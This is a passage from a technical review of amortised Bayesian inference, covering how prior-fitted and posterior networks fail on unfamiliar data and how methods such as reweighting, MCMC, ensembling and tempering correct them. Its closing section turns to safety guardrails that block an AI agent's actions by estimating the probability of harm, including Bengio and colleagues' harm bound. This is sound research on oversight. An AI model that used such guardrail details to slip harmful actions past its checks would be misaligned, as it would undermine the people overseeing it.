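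The forecast of 0.1 is wrong under the training prior, but it might be right for the actual coin. If someone swapped the 0.9 coin for the 0.1 coin after the twentieth toss, the 40 tosses would have a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Even with a prior probability of one in a billion, that swap would be a more likely explanation than a single fair coin. The exact mixture over three unchanging coins assigns zero probability to a swap, so the network that forecasts 0.1 would predict better in this case.

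### Splitting the error in deployment

Hülskamp and colleagues give a formula that separates these sources of error for PFNs. They write Π for the training prior and Π′ for the distribution that the network faces in use. Both are distributions over pairs, each consisting of a task and a number of examples in the context. They first split the distribution in use into two parts:

Π′ = λ Π̃ + (1 − λ) Π′⊥

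Π̃ contains only pairs that training could have produced, though perhaps in different proportions. Π′⊥ contains only pairs to which the training prior gives zero probability. The number λ is the share of Π̃.

Let R be the network's expected log loss in use, and H the loss of a forecaster who knows the true task every time. The difference between them is

R − H = P + λ (A + C + Γ) + (1 − λ) O

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Can it be negative? |
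|---|---|---|---|
| P | Coverage | Average divergence between the real task and the closest task the prior allows | No |
| A | Amortisation | Average amortisation gap under the training prior | No |
| C | Context | Loss that even the exact Bayesian predictor has under the training prior, because the context leaves the task uncertain | No |
| Γ | Transport | Change in average loss because some tasks are more common in use than in training | Yes |
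| O | Off-support | The network's loss compared with the closest allowed task, on pairs training could not produce | Yes |

The transport term Γ is the covariance, under the training prior, between how over-represented a task is in use and how badly the network does on it. Suppose that a network's excess loss is 0.30 bits on the fair coin and 0.15 bits on each biased coin, an average of 0.20. If users toss only fair coins, the average rises to 0.30, so Γ is +0.10. If they toss only biased coins, the average falls to 0.15, so Γ is −0.05. A mismatch between training and use is therefore harmful only when it favours the tasks that the network handles badly.

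The coin with a 70% chance of heads illustrates the off-support term. The closest coin in the box is the fair one, at a divergence of 0.12 bits per toss, so the 70% coin contributes 0.12 bits to the coverage error. The exact mixture eventually converges on the fair coin, so its off-support term shrinks to zero and the 0.12 bits remain. A network that had learned to estimate the bias from the proportion of heads would eventually forecast a 70% chance of heads. Its off-support term would then be −0.12 bits, cancelling the coverage error. The transformers that solved regression tasks outside their training prior did something similar.

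Coverage depends only on the rule that links inputs to labels. A table whose inputs are unlike any in training adds nothing to P if the prior contains its labelling rule, but it can still add to O.

Pretraining directly targets only A, and the formula evaluates A under the training prior even when the network is used on data from outside that prior. The amortisation error can therefore be close to zero while the errors from Γ and O are large. The formula identifies possible sources of error but does not show which is largest, and Hülskamp and colleagues leave open how large P, Γ and O are for real PFNs.

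### Sequences four times as long

Grau-Moya and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with an exact method outside the support of the training distribution. They trained networks on 256-symbol sequences from variable-order Markov sources and tested them on 1,024-symbol sequences. Context tree weighting (CTW) gives the exact answer for these sources at any length.

The transformers failed at 1,024 symbols, although the largest had done best of all the networks at the training length. The LSTMs deteriorated slowly and did best on the longer sequences. The same group also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Again, transformers were clearly the best at the training length but failed on longer sequences. Accuracy at the training length was therefore a poor guide to which network would cope with longer sequences.

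*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that positional encodings probably caused the transformers' failure. These encodings mark each symbol's position in the sequence, and training never used the ones for positions 257 to 1,024. An LSTM applies the same update at every step and doesn't need them. If this explanation is right, the failure has little to do with Bayesian inference, and another way of encoding position might prevent it.

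Longer inputs do not always cause a collapse. Hülskamp and colleagues trained small versions of TabICLv2 on tables of up to 1,024 rows and then gave them contexts of 10,000 rows. The share of cases in which two separately trained networks chose different labels rose only from 7.5% to 8.0% for the smallest version, and from 5.9% to 6.5% for the largest. The order of a table's rows carries no information, so a PFN does not need row positions. But both networks could also have made the same error, which this comparison cannot detect.

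TabICLv2 multiplies its attention scores by a factor that depends on the length of the input. The original design sets no upper limit on this factor, so on inputs longer than those in training it can grow until the attention stops working properly. Hülskamp and colleagues cap the factor in their full-size networks.

### Stretched inputs and unfamiliar tables

The same group tested rare inputs against a near-exact reference. Their PFN had trained on tables with one to eight features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and labels from a small random network. For the test, they multiplied the features of four-feature tables by 1.5, 2 or 3, then labelled the tables with the same kind of random network. The labelling rule does not depend on the features' distribution, so the exact posterior predictive was still the right target. They estimated it with the same long MCMC runs as before.

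We can use the bell curve to calculate how unusual these inputs are. With four features and a factor of 1.5, a typical row lies as far from the centre as the outermost 6% of training rows. That share falls to 0.3% with a factor of 2 and to 3 in 10 million with a factor of 3.

At every context size from 64 examples upwards, the PFN's gap to the reference grew with the stretch factor. With 4,096 examples, the gap was larger than the reference's own excess loss over a forecaster who knew the true labelling network, so departing from Bayes' rule added more to the PFN's loss than all the remaining uncertainty about the task. Two PFNs that differed only in how often they had trained on small and large tables performed similarly on normal features, but their performance differed much more on stretched ones.

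Real datasets have no such reference, so Hülskamp and colleagues again measured disagreement between networks. They trained eight full-size TabICLv2 networks and compared them on 30 datasets within the limits of the training prior and 38 others. The others exceeded those limits in rows, features or classes, or their test cases came from a different period or group than the examples in the context. The median divergence of the networks' forecasts from their average was 0.0011 nats on the familiar datasets and 0.0043 on the unfamiliar ones.

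The networks chose different labels on a median of 1.0% of familiar cases and 2.2% of unfamiliar ones, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The unfamiliar datasets also had more features (a median of 152 against 20), so some of the extra disagreement may come from harder problems.

### When the simulator is wrong

When scientists train a posterior network on a simulator, their model is misspecified if the simulator differs from nature. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, call this difference a simulation gap. They found that errors in the network's posterior grew as the data became less like typical simulations.

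When the simulator is wrong, its exact posterior may be misleading, and the network may also fail to compute that posterior because the real data differ from everything it trained on. Only a comparison with the exact posterior can separate these two errors. If a slow MCMC run on the same data gives the same wrong answer as the network, the simulator needs changing, but if MCMC gives a better answer, the network needs changing.

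In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) tested networks on linear regression with several kinds of noise but had no exact reference to compare them with. The networks estimated 20 coefficients from a set of examples. The table shows their mean squared errors and how often their 95% intervals contained the true value.

| Noise | Deep Sets, error | Deep Sets, coverage | Set Transformer, error | Set Transformer, coverage |
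|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 6.86 | 98.0% | 1.72 | 98.4% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 7.17 | 97.4% | 1.56 | 99.1% |
| Skewed, worst case for each network | 8.00 | 97.4% | 1.73 | 98.6% |
| Two clusters, far apart | 9.99 | 95.3% | 3.36 | 95.5% |

Deep Sets processes each example separately and adds up the results, while a Set Transformer also compares the examples with one another. Skewed noise made little difference to the Set Transformer, but noise in two separate clusters roughly doubled its error. Its intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

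This is weak evidence of robustness. Shreshtth and colleagues do not say which noise the networks were trained on, so the size of the shift is unclear. Tripling the standard deviation of the bell curve multiplies the error of ordinary least squares by nine, but the Set Transformer's error did not rise. Most of its error must therefore have come from something other than noise, which makes the test insensitive to changes in the noise. Shreshtth and colleagues also attribute some of the high coverage to wide intervals. They describe the Set Transformer's estimates as largely insensitive to the type of noise, but later write that it has difficulty generalising across complex noise.

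Misspecification also arises when a predictor starts to act. Suppose there are two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1. An expert who can see which coin is in play bets on heads for the first and tails for the second. A predictor trained on records of these bets learns that a bet on heads means the 0.9 coin is in play. If the predictor then places its own bets by sampling from its forecasts, it may bet on heads by chance. It may then forecast heads with probability 0.9, although its own bet carries no information about the coin. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls this error a causal delusion. An exact mixture over the same records would make the same error unless its update rule were changed to ignore the predictor's own actions.

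### Networks that cope with unfamiliar data

Early results suggested that transformers could use only the classes of function they had trained on, though later evidence is more mixed. In 2023, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of function classes. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, these transformers could identify the right class from the examples in their input, but only if they had seen that class in training.

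In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on synthetic data to produce samples from full posteriors, then tested them on 50 new synthetic datasets and 17 real ones. To measure accuracy, they trained a classifier to tell the transformers' samples from reference samples, which came from an exact formula where one existed and from HMC otherwise. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 means it could separate them perfectly. The last column gives the best score among several variational methods that they fitted separately to each dataset.

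| Statistical model | Network, synthetic data | Network, real data | Best variational method, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.657 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.825 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

For regression, the network was no less accurate on real data than on synthetic data. For factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, its score was clearly worse on real data but still better than those of the variational methods. Scores well above 0.5 need not mean a poor approximation. In one regression setting with an exact formula, HMC itself scored 0.745 on synthetic data, against 0.765 for the network. On a different measure of distance, the best variational method did better than the network for factor analysis on real data (0.251 against 0.583), but Reuter and colleagues suspect a numerical problem.

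The real datasets were an easier test than they may appear. Reuter and colleagues had included data from TabPFN's synthetic generator in training so that the networks would work on real tables. They also compared each network's output with the posterior under the assumed statistical model, so a poor fit between that model and the data would not have counted as an error. When they changed the test distribution, accuracy stayed fairly stable under small changes and fell steadily under larger ones.

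Large language models can predict some kinds of data that they were not trained on. A model's total log loss on a file equals the file's length when compressed with that model, so good compression means good prediction. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Delétang and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed the raw bytes of images to 48.0% of their original size and those of speech recordings to 21.0%. PNG, which is designed for images, achieved 61.7%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, achieved 30.3%.

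These figures exclude the size of the model, which is much larger than the one gigabyte of test data. This makes Chinchilla impractical for saving disk space, but it does not weaken the evidence about generalisation, because the weights were fixed before the model received any images. A more important limit is that PNG and FLAC are only practical baselines. Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive under Chinchilla's training distribution, so the test shows that the model predicts unfamiliar data usefully, but not that its predictions are Bayesian.

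### Broad training data or inductive bias

The success on images and sound has two possible explanations. The training text may be so varied that it includes patterns like those in image and audio files, in which case these inputs are rare but within the support of the training distribution. Or the inputs may be outside the support, and the network's inductive bias happens to suit them. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats this as an open question, partly because nobody has a good definition of a "task" for text from the whole internet, which leaves the boundary of the training distribution unclear.

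A clear boundary would not settle the question, because an input can be inside the support and still have almost no influence on training, as with twenty heads followed by twenty tails in the coin box example. Training determines the network's answer to such an input only if it included enough similar inputs, and the network's inductive bias affects which inputs count as similar. A network that counts heads and tails treats all sequences with twenty of each as alike, but one that treats long runs differently does not.

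Controlled experiments show that architecture and training data can both affect how a network handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the length test, LSTMs and transformers behaved very differently despite being trained on the same data. In regression, the same architecture generalised beyond its training tasks only when those tasks were varied enough.

To make the training data as broad as possible, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated sequences by running random programs on a simple simulated computer that can, in principle, run any program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 symbols. Training on these outputs brought some transfer to other problems, but the architecture influenced which ones. Transformers gained a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs gained the most on the Markov sources.

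Larger language models may transfer better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but the evidence does not separate the effect of size from that of training data. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained networks with up to 20 million weights on text, images, audio or combinations of them. These networks compressed new data very well when it was of a kind they had trained on, but not when it was of another kind. Only models with billions of weights transferred from text to images and sound, and those models had also trained on much larger and more varied collections of text. Separating the two effects would require training large networks on narrow data and small ones on broad data.

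### Is explicit inference any safer?

CTW succeeded on long sequences under conditions that favour explicit inference, because its mixture included the true source. Explicit Bayesian neural networks, whose hypotheses are settings of the weights, have done worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) carefully sampled these networks' posteriors by HMC. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example because noise had corrupted the images, the averaged forecasts were poor and could be worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way. This supports the objection that replacing an amortised network with explicit inference would not make predictions on unfamiliar inputs reliable.

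They trace the problem to directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Suppose a label is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and x₂ is zero in every training example, like a corner pixel that is always black. The data contain no information about w₂, so its posterior equals its prior, say a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets w₂ to 0.

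Now a new input arrives with x₂ = 3. If the data have already determined w₁, the Bayesian forecast has a variance of 1 + 3² = 10, while the single network's forecast still has a variance of 1. Which does better depends on the true value of w₂:

| True w₂ | Bayesian average, excess loss | Single network, excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 3.6 bits | 26 bits |

The Bayesian forecast is the better choice if the prior describes w₂ correctly, but for real images it often does not. A pixel that is black in every training image may have nothing to do with the label, in which case noise that brightens it should not affect the forecast. In a deep network, the undetermined weights also disturb the hidden units, so the average forecast can become wrong as well as less certain. The failure is thus due to a misspecified prior, and Izmailov and colleagues improved the results by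 choosing priors that account for how the training inputs vary.

The objection is therefore right about explicit inference with a poor prior, but explicit inference still follows its stated prior, whereas a PFN can depart from it. In the test with stretched features, the MCMC reference, an explicit posterior over the weights of a small network, predicted better than the PFN. It had the advantage of an exactly correct prior. It also analysed each table from scratch, so it did not rely on new tables resembling earlier ones. A PFN can fail when a whole table is unlike its training tables or when a new row is unlike the other rows in its table, and only the second problem affects an explicit Bayesian network.

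Putting a posterior over the PFN's own weights does not give it the same advantage. Hülskamp and colleagues tried this with a variational method that fits a bell curve to each weight and averages the forecasts of networks sampled from those curves. With 1,000 rows of context, within the training range, averaging improved the log loss by 0.2% to 2.5%. With 10,000 rows, it brought no significant improvement at any network size. MCMC chains started from trained networks improved the log loss at both context sizes, but by no more than about 0.4%. These posteriors describe uncertainty about which weights best fit the training tables, but tables outside the training range may require a function that none of the sampled networks computes.

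## Methods that correct or replace the amortised answer

Anyone who can compute the prior and the likelihood can check a network's posterior, because the exact posterior is proportional to their product. Testing one hypothesis this way is usually quick. The slow part of explicit inference is finding the few probable hypotheses among the many improbable ones, and a network's rough answer is often a good indication of which hypotheses to test.

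### Reweighting the network's posterior

Importance sampling corrects a posterior network's answer q for data y in three steps:

1. Draw many hypotheses z from q.
2. Give each one the weight w = p(z) p(y|z) / q(z), which is prior times likelihood divided by the network's probability.
3. Divide each weight by the total, and use the weighted sample in place of q.

Suppose a coin from the box of three has landed heads twice, and the network's posterior is spread too evenly across the three coins. The last column gives the result for 1,000 samples divided among the coins exactly in proportion to the network's posterior.

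| Coin | Network's posterior | Prior × likelihood | Weight of each sample | Corrected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.067 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0833 | 0.185 | 0.234 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.2700 | 0.540 | 0.757 |

The corrected posterior is the exact one, but in a real run the proportions vary by chance, and uneven weights make this error larger. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much precision the uneven weights lose. Here the 1,000 weighted samples give about as much precision as 790 samples from the exact posterior.

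The correction fails if the network leaves out a probable hypothesis. After two tails, the exact weight of the 0.1 coin is 0.757. If the network gives that coin a probability of zero, and the other two 0.6 and 0.4, the samples will never include the 0.1 coin. Reweighting then makes the fair coin 96% probable. The effective sample size is 65% of the total, so the usual check does not detect the error.

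A very small probability causes a different problem. If the network gives the 0.1 coin a probability of 0.001, about nine in ten sets of 100 draws will not include it. When a set includes it once, that draw carries about 97% of the total weight. The estimate converges to the right answer, but needs many thousands of draws to get close.

A network trained on the variational autoencoder's objective, which only lightly penalises omissions, is therefore a risky choice for reweighting.

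### One network for many statistical models

Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, combined importance sampling with a network that takes the statistical model as an input. The user supplies the type and parameters of the prior and of each observation's likelihood, along with the data. The network returns a bell curve over the unknown quantities in about 15 milliseconds. Training covered models with up to 16 unknowns and 256 observations, and took less than a day on one GPU.

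On 18 tasks with exact formulas, reweighting cut the average error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012, and the relative error in the covariance (the spreads and correlations) from 0.073 to 0.045. On 12 real datasets, Ko and Domke drew up to 500 million samples per task, which took 2 to 10 seconds. The results were closer to those of a very long MCMC run than any competing method's results were, even with the most computation that method was given. The times are hard to compare because the network ran on a GPU and the other methods ran on a single processor core. On artificial tasks with few observations or several types of likelihood, MCMC was still more accurate given enough time.

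They also tested models larger than any in training. The table gives the distance from the reference posterior.

| What exceeded the training range | Network alone | After reweighting | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |
| Unknowns | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |

Reweighting took less than half a second per task, while MCMC took 95 to 308 seconds. Reweighting helped least when the number of unknowns was the only thing that was too large. In those tasks it raised the average covariance error from 0.234 to 0.323, though this could be chance, since there were six runs and their results varied widely. Those tasks had the fewest observations per unknown, so their posteriors were probably the least Gaussian.

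Such trouble was partly detectable from the weights. With 4 unknowns and 256 observations, the effective sample size was 95% of the total. With 16 unknowns and a single observation it was 47%, and in a quarter of those tasks the largest weights were extreme enough to make the result suspect by a common rule. When a variational method fitted Gaussians to each task separately, about half of the tasks had weights that extreme.

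The design also limits forgetting. To add a type of likelihood that was missing from training, Ko and Domke trained a small adapter and left the rest of the network unchanged, so its answers for the original types stayed the same. Training the adapter took about five GPU-hours, compared with more than eight for retraining the whole network. The adapter's direct answers were less accurate (an error of 0.059 against 0.046), but reweighting with 4,096 samples removed the difference.

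### Continuing from the network's answer

A user can instead start an MCMC chain from the network's samples. Each step proposes a hypothesis and compares its prior times likelihood with that of the current one. The chain always moves if the new value is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new value divided by the current one. Unlike importance sampling, it can reach a hypothesis that the network left out. After two tails, a chain that starts at the fair coin and proposes one of the three coins at random reaches the 0.1 coin after three proposals on average. In larger problems the chain can still get stuck in one cluster of hypotheses, so a good starting point saves time but doesn't guarantee that the chain will reach the other clusters.

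Semi-amortised variational inference applies the same idea to the variational autoencoder. The encoder gives an initial mean and spread for an image, and gradient steps then adjust them for that image alone, raising the lower bound L and so bringing the bell curve closer to the exact posterior. This removes the error that comes from sharing one encoder among all images, but not the error that comes from approximating the posterior with a bell curve.

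Comparing variational fitting with Ko and Domke's network gives indirect evidence of how much such steps can add. Bell curves fitted from scratch for up to 30,000 steps per task had errors about as large as those from the network's single pass. On tasks with few observations or mixed likelihoods, the fitted curves were worse starting points for reweighting, and fitting them for longer did not reliably help. A likely reason is that L favours narrow curves, so refining before reweighting may make the final result worse.

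### Refining an answer over several batches

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) avoid the limit of a transformer's context window in *Iterative Amortized Inference* by applying one network repeatedly. At each step, the network receives its current answer and a new batch of up to 100 examples, and outputs a better answer. The network is trained to improve the answer over a single step, so gradients do not have to be tracked through the whole chain.

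The answer can be the parameters of a fixed model, a short vector that a second network interprets, or the prediction for one query. The third version extends ordinary in-context prediction. The table shows its classification errors on new tasks, each with a new assignment of labels to images.

| Training images | Test images | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
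| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs | 43.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 73.9% | 59.4% | 54.2% |

More steps did not always reduce the error. When the task was to put 20 variables in causal order and the functions linking them differed from those in training, the error in one setting fell from 0.51 after one step to 0.33 after five, then rose to 0.61 after ten.

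Each step also brings new examples, so the gains combine the effects of more data and more computation. Mittal and colleagues measured prediction error, which does not show whether the answers moved closer to the exact posterior predictive. There is reason to expect a gap between the answers and the exact posterior predictive, because a forecast alone does not show how much evidence supports it. A network that receives only its last forecast and a new batch therefore lacks the information needed to determine how much to revise that forecast.

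### Training on real data without labels

Real data have no labels that give the true hypothesis, so they cannot enter the usual training loss of a posterior network. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, use a rearrangement of Bayes' rule to train on them anyway:

p(x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(θ|x)

The left side does not depend on the hypothesis θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. The right side is the importance weight when the network's posterior is in the denominator. After two heads, the exact posterior gives all three coins a weight of 0.357. The network in the first table gives them different weights, 0.067, 0.185 and 0.540, so its posterior must be wrong. This calculation doesn't require knowing which coin was flipped.

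The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithm of this weight, over hypotheses drawn from the network's current posterior. It is 0.39 for the network in the table and zero for the exact posterior. Training adds it to the ordinary loss on simulated data. If the likelihood is known, the exact posterior minimises both losses, so in principle they do not conflict. The method adds computation only during training. It needs a network whose density is quick to evaluate, which makes diffusion models impractical.

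The proof requires checking the weight at every value the exact posterior considers possible, but samples from the network may not include them all. Suppose that after two tails a network gave the fair coin 0.96, the 0.9 coin 0.04 and the 0.1 coin zero. The weights would be almost equal for the two coins it could sample, so its self-consistency loss would be almost zero even though it left out the most probable coin. Training on simulated data penalises this error, but only for inputs similar to the simulations.

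Mishra and colleagues first tried to recover ten unknown means from data unlike the simulations. The ordinary network's posterior collapsed almost to a point when the observations were around 2. Adding the new loss, with 32 unlabelled datasets centred on 3, gave nearly exact posteriors even for observations beyond 3. Four unlabelled datasets alongside 1,024 simulated ones were enough for a clear improvement. In a study of air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the unlabelled training data came from eight countries, and the results agreed closely with MCMC for all but one country.

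Later tests were less favourable for data left out of training. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, estimated p(x), which researchers use to compare statistical models. Their data included the response times of 17 people in a word-recognition task. When the self-consistency loss covered all 17, the estimates were nearly exact. When it covered ten, the estimates for the other seven improved but still had visible errors. Including every dataset of interest in training gives the best results but loses part of the benefit of amortisation, since new data would require more training.

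Both groups found self-consistency training weaker when a second network has to learn the likelihood. The two networks can be perfectly consistent with each other and still useless if the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network gives the data the same probability under every hypothesis. In the response-time study, self-consistency training with a learned likelihood brought no apparent improvement.

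### Averaging separately trained networks

Averaging needs neither a likelihood nor a posterior, so it works for PFNs. Hülskamp and colleagues use a standard identity to show what it can achieve. Let p be the exact forecast, q₁ to q_K the forecasts of K networks, and q̄ their average. Then

(1/K) Σ KL(p ‖ qₖ) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

Δ = E[log q̄(y)] − (1/K) Σ E[log qₖ(y)]

where the expectations are over outcomes y drawn from p. The term Δ is the ensemble's gain over its average member. It is never negative, because the logarithm curves downwards, and it is zero only if the networks agree. Researchers can estimate it from log losses on data drawn from the prior, without knowing p. The remaining term, KL(p ‖ q̄), is the error that the networks share.

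Suppose the exact probability of heads is 0.713. If two networks output 0.663 and 0.763, their average divergence is 0.009 bits, and averaging their forecasts removes all of it. If both networks overestimate the probability, at 0.763 and 0.783, averaging only reduces the divergence from 0.0145 to 0.0140 bits. Adding more networks with the same bias would not help, and networks with the same architecture, training prior and optimiser could share a bias for many reasons.

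On 30 real datasets, ensembles of four or eight small TabICLv2 networks improved on their average member's log predictive density by 1.7–3.1% with 1,000 rows of context, which is within the training range, and by 1.8–2.8% with 10,000 rows. The largest of the small networks gained least at both context lengths. With 1,000 rows, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next size up.

Hülskamp and colleagues then trained eight full-size networks for classification and eight for regression, each for 27.5% of the steps used for the official TabICLv2. The ensembles beat their average member on all 38 classification datasets and all 13 regression datasets. The classification ensemble scored 1552 on a rating scale based on head-to-head comparisons, and the official network scored 1575, a difference within the margin of error. Because the eight networks can train in parallel, training took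 0.37 times as long as it did for the official network. But the eight networks used 2.2 times as many training steps in total, and every forecast needs eight passes instead of one.

### Making the prior explicit again

None of these corrections gives the user a prior to edit. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, learn one from a collection of related datasets and store it separately from the part that does inference. Their model is a Bayesian neural network whose weights have bell-curve priors with learned means and covariances. An inference network turns each example into an artificial target and a noise level for every hidden unit. Each layer then becomes a linear regression, for which an exact formula gives the covariance S of the posterior over its weights:

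S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + φᵀΛφ

Here Σ is the prior covariance, φ contains the layer's inputs, and Λ contains the precisions (inverse variances) of the artificial targets. Each example adds a term to the sum, so processing a large dataset in batches, one layer at a time, gives the same posterior as processing all the data at once, which the stepwise refinement described above does not guarantee. The posterior is still approximate, because a network produces the artificial targets.

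Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the sawtooth waves and step functions in the training data. Rochussen and Fortuin then tested the learned priors with six inference methods, including MCMC, on three artificial problems and a rainfall prediction problem. Predictions improved in almost every case, but large differences between the methods remained, so accurate inference was still necessary even with a good prior.

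Keeping the prior separate from the inference method makes it possible to learn only part of the prior, which helps when there are few training datasets. In one test, the model learned from data on male and female abalones and predicted the ages of infant ones. A fully learned prior overfitted the two training datasets, and the best results came from learning 80% of the prior and fixing the rest at standard values. For gene-expression data with ten training datasets, learning 50% worked best. A PFN doesn't allow this choice, because the same weights encode both the prior and the inference method.

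The method needs several related datasets, and its computation grows quickly with network width. Its prior is also harder to read than a list of coins, and the practical way to inspect it is to draw functions from it.

### Tempering for a wrong model

An exact posterior can be badly overconfident when every hypothesis is wrong. Like Grünwald and van Ommen's fix for regression, tempering raises the likelihood to a power β, usually below one:

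p_β(θ|x) ∝ p(θ) p(x|θ)^β

Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives 70 heads in 100 tosses. The ordinary posterior over the three coins puts almost all its weight on the fair coin, so the forecast is a 50% chance of heads. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.67 on the fair coin and 0.33 on the 0.9 coin, so the forecast is 63%. This cuts the expected excess loss on the next toss from 0.12 bits to 0.015. The benefit does not last if β stays fixed, because after 1,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the tempered posterior puts as much weight on the fair coin as the ordinary one did after 100.

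Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network that takes both the data and β as inputs, so a user can try many values of β without running inference again. They can train it by reweighting ordinary simulations by the likelihood to the power β − 1, or by generating new training pairs from the tempered distribution, using a learned approximation to its gradient.

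On four standard benchmarks, the network's samples were broadly comparable to those of slower samplers that run separately for each β. Reweighting worked best with β near one. At small β, a few simulations received most of the weight, and reweighting cannot recover regions that the simulations never reached. Generating new pairs was more robust at small β on two of the benchmarks, but errors in the learned gradient affected it, especially when the posterior had separate peaks.

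There is little evidence that this helps when the simulator is wrong. Sun and colleagues applied the reweighting version to recordings from real neurons, which their simulator does not describe perfectly. The posteriors for β = 0.1, 1 and 2 were similar for most parameters. If the recordings had determined a parameter well, raising β from 0.1 to 2 should have made its posterior about 4.5 times narrower. Either the recordings constrained most of the parameters only weakly, or the network did not respond properly to β, and there was no reference posterior to show which.

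### Losses that remain

PFNs for tables have the fewest remedies because they output predictions without a posterior to reweight, and their priors over causal graphs have no computable likelihood. Averaging produced the largest measured gain for these networks among the methods covered here, but it does not remove errors that the averaged predictions share.

Sampling from a posterior network can miss a very rare hypothesis even when the likelihood can be computed. Suppose the network gives the two-headed coin a probability of one in a billion after 200 heads, when the exact probability is over 99.9%. Drawing 500 million samples, the largest number in Ko and Domke's tests, would give only a 39% chance of getting that coin at least once. A program that had the coin on its list of hypotheses would find it with a single likelihood calculation.

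Importance sampling, MCMC and an exactly self-consistent network all give zero weight to a hypothesis missing from the prior, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Tempering reduces the resulting overconfidence but cannot add the coin to the prior. A learned prior can include it only if the training datasets contain evidence for it.

These methods also cannot recover facts that further training has erased from a network's weights. Importance sampling can correct the probabilities of answers the network still proposes, given a likelihood to check them against. If the correct answer is no longer among them, someone has to supply it from outside the network.

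## Safety proposals that rely on an approximate posterior

Losing an improbable hypothesis usually does little damage to a forecaster's average score. It matters much more in a safety system that decides which actions to block, because the improbable hypothesis may be the only one that predicts a disaster.

### A hypothesis that an average hides

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and a separate program, called a guardrail, blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds 5%. Two hypotheses fit the data. One has a posterior probability of 98% and predicts no harm, while the other has 2% and predicts certain harm. Averaged over both hypotheses, the probability of harm is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 2%, so the guardrail allows the action.

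A single well-established hypothesis, under which the action causes harm one time in fifty, would give the same forecast, but the two cases differ if the agent repeats the action. Over 50 repetitions, the chance of at least one harmful result is 64% under the well-established hypothesis. With the two competing hypotheses it stays at 2%, because the action causes harm either every time or never.

A more cautious guardrail would check every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 1% and block the action if the probability of harm under any of them is above 5%. It would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second. It needs the posterior to distinguish the two cases, because the forecast is 2% in both.

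This rule is not always better than averaging. Someone who faces the decision once, trusts the probabilities and cares only about expected harm should treat the two cases alike. Lowering the threshold to 1% would also block both cases. The cautious rule is for people who want assurance whichever hypothesis is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the situation to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unidentified member has the correct theory. The others can outvote that member, but the highest harm probability any member gives is at least as high as the correct one.

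### The Bayesian harm bound

The 2024 paper formalises this idea in two theorems. Both assume that the true theory belongs to a countable, possibly infinite, set of theories and has a prior probability above zero.

The first theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory and selects the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0 and 0.02, so it selects the second theory. It then uses that theory's prediction, 100%, and blocks the action. With enough data, the selected theory's harm prediction is at least as high as the true theory's, because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior, and another theory can then have a larger product only by assigning harm a higher probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

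Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* describes a similar test that compares the product with the threshold. This test is never stricter than averaging at the same threshold, because the average is the sum of all the products. The theorem's version is stricter because it uses the selected theory's full prediction.

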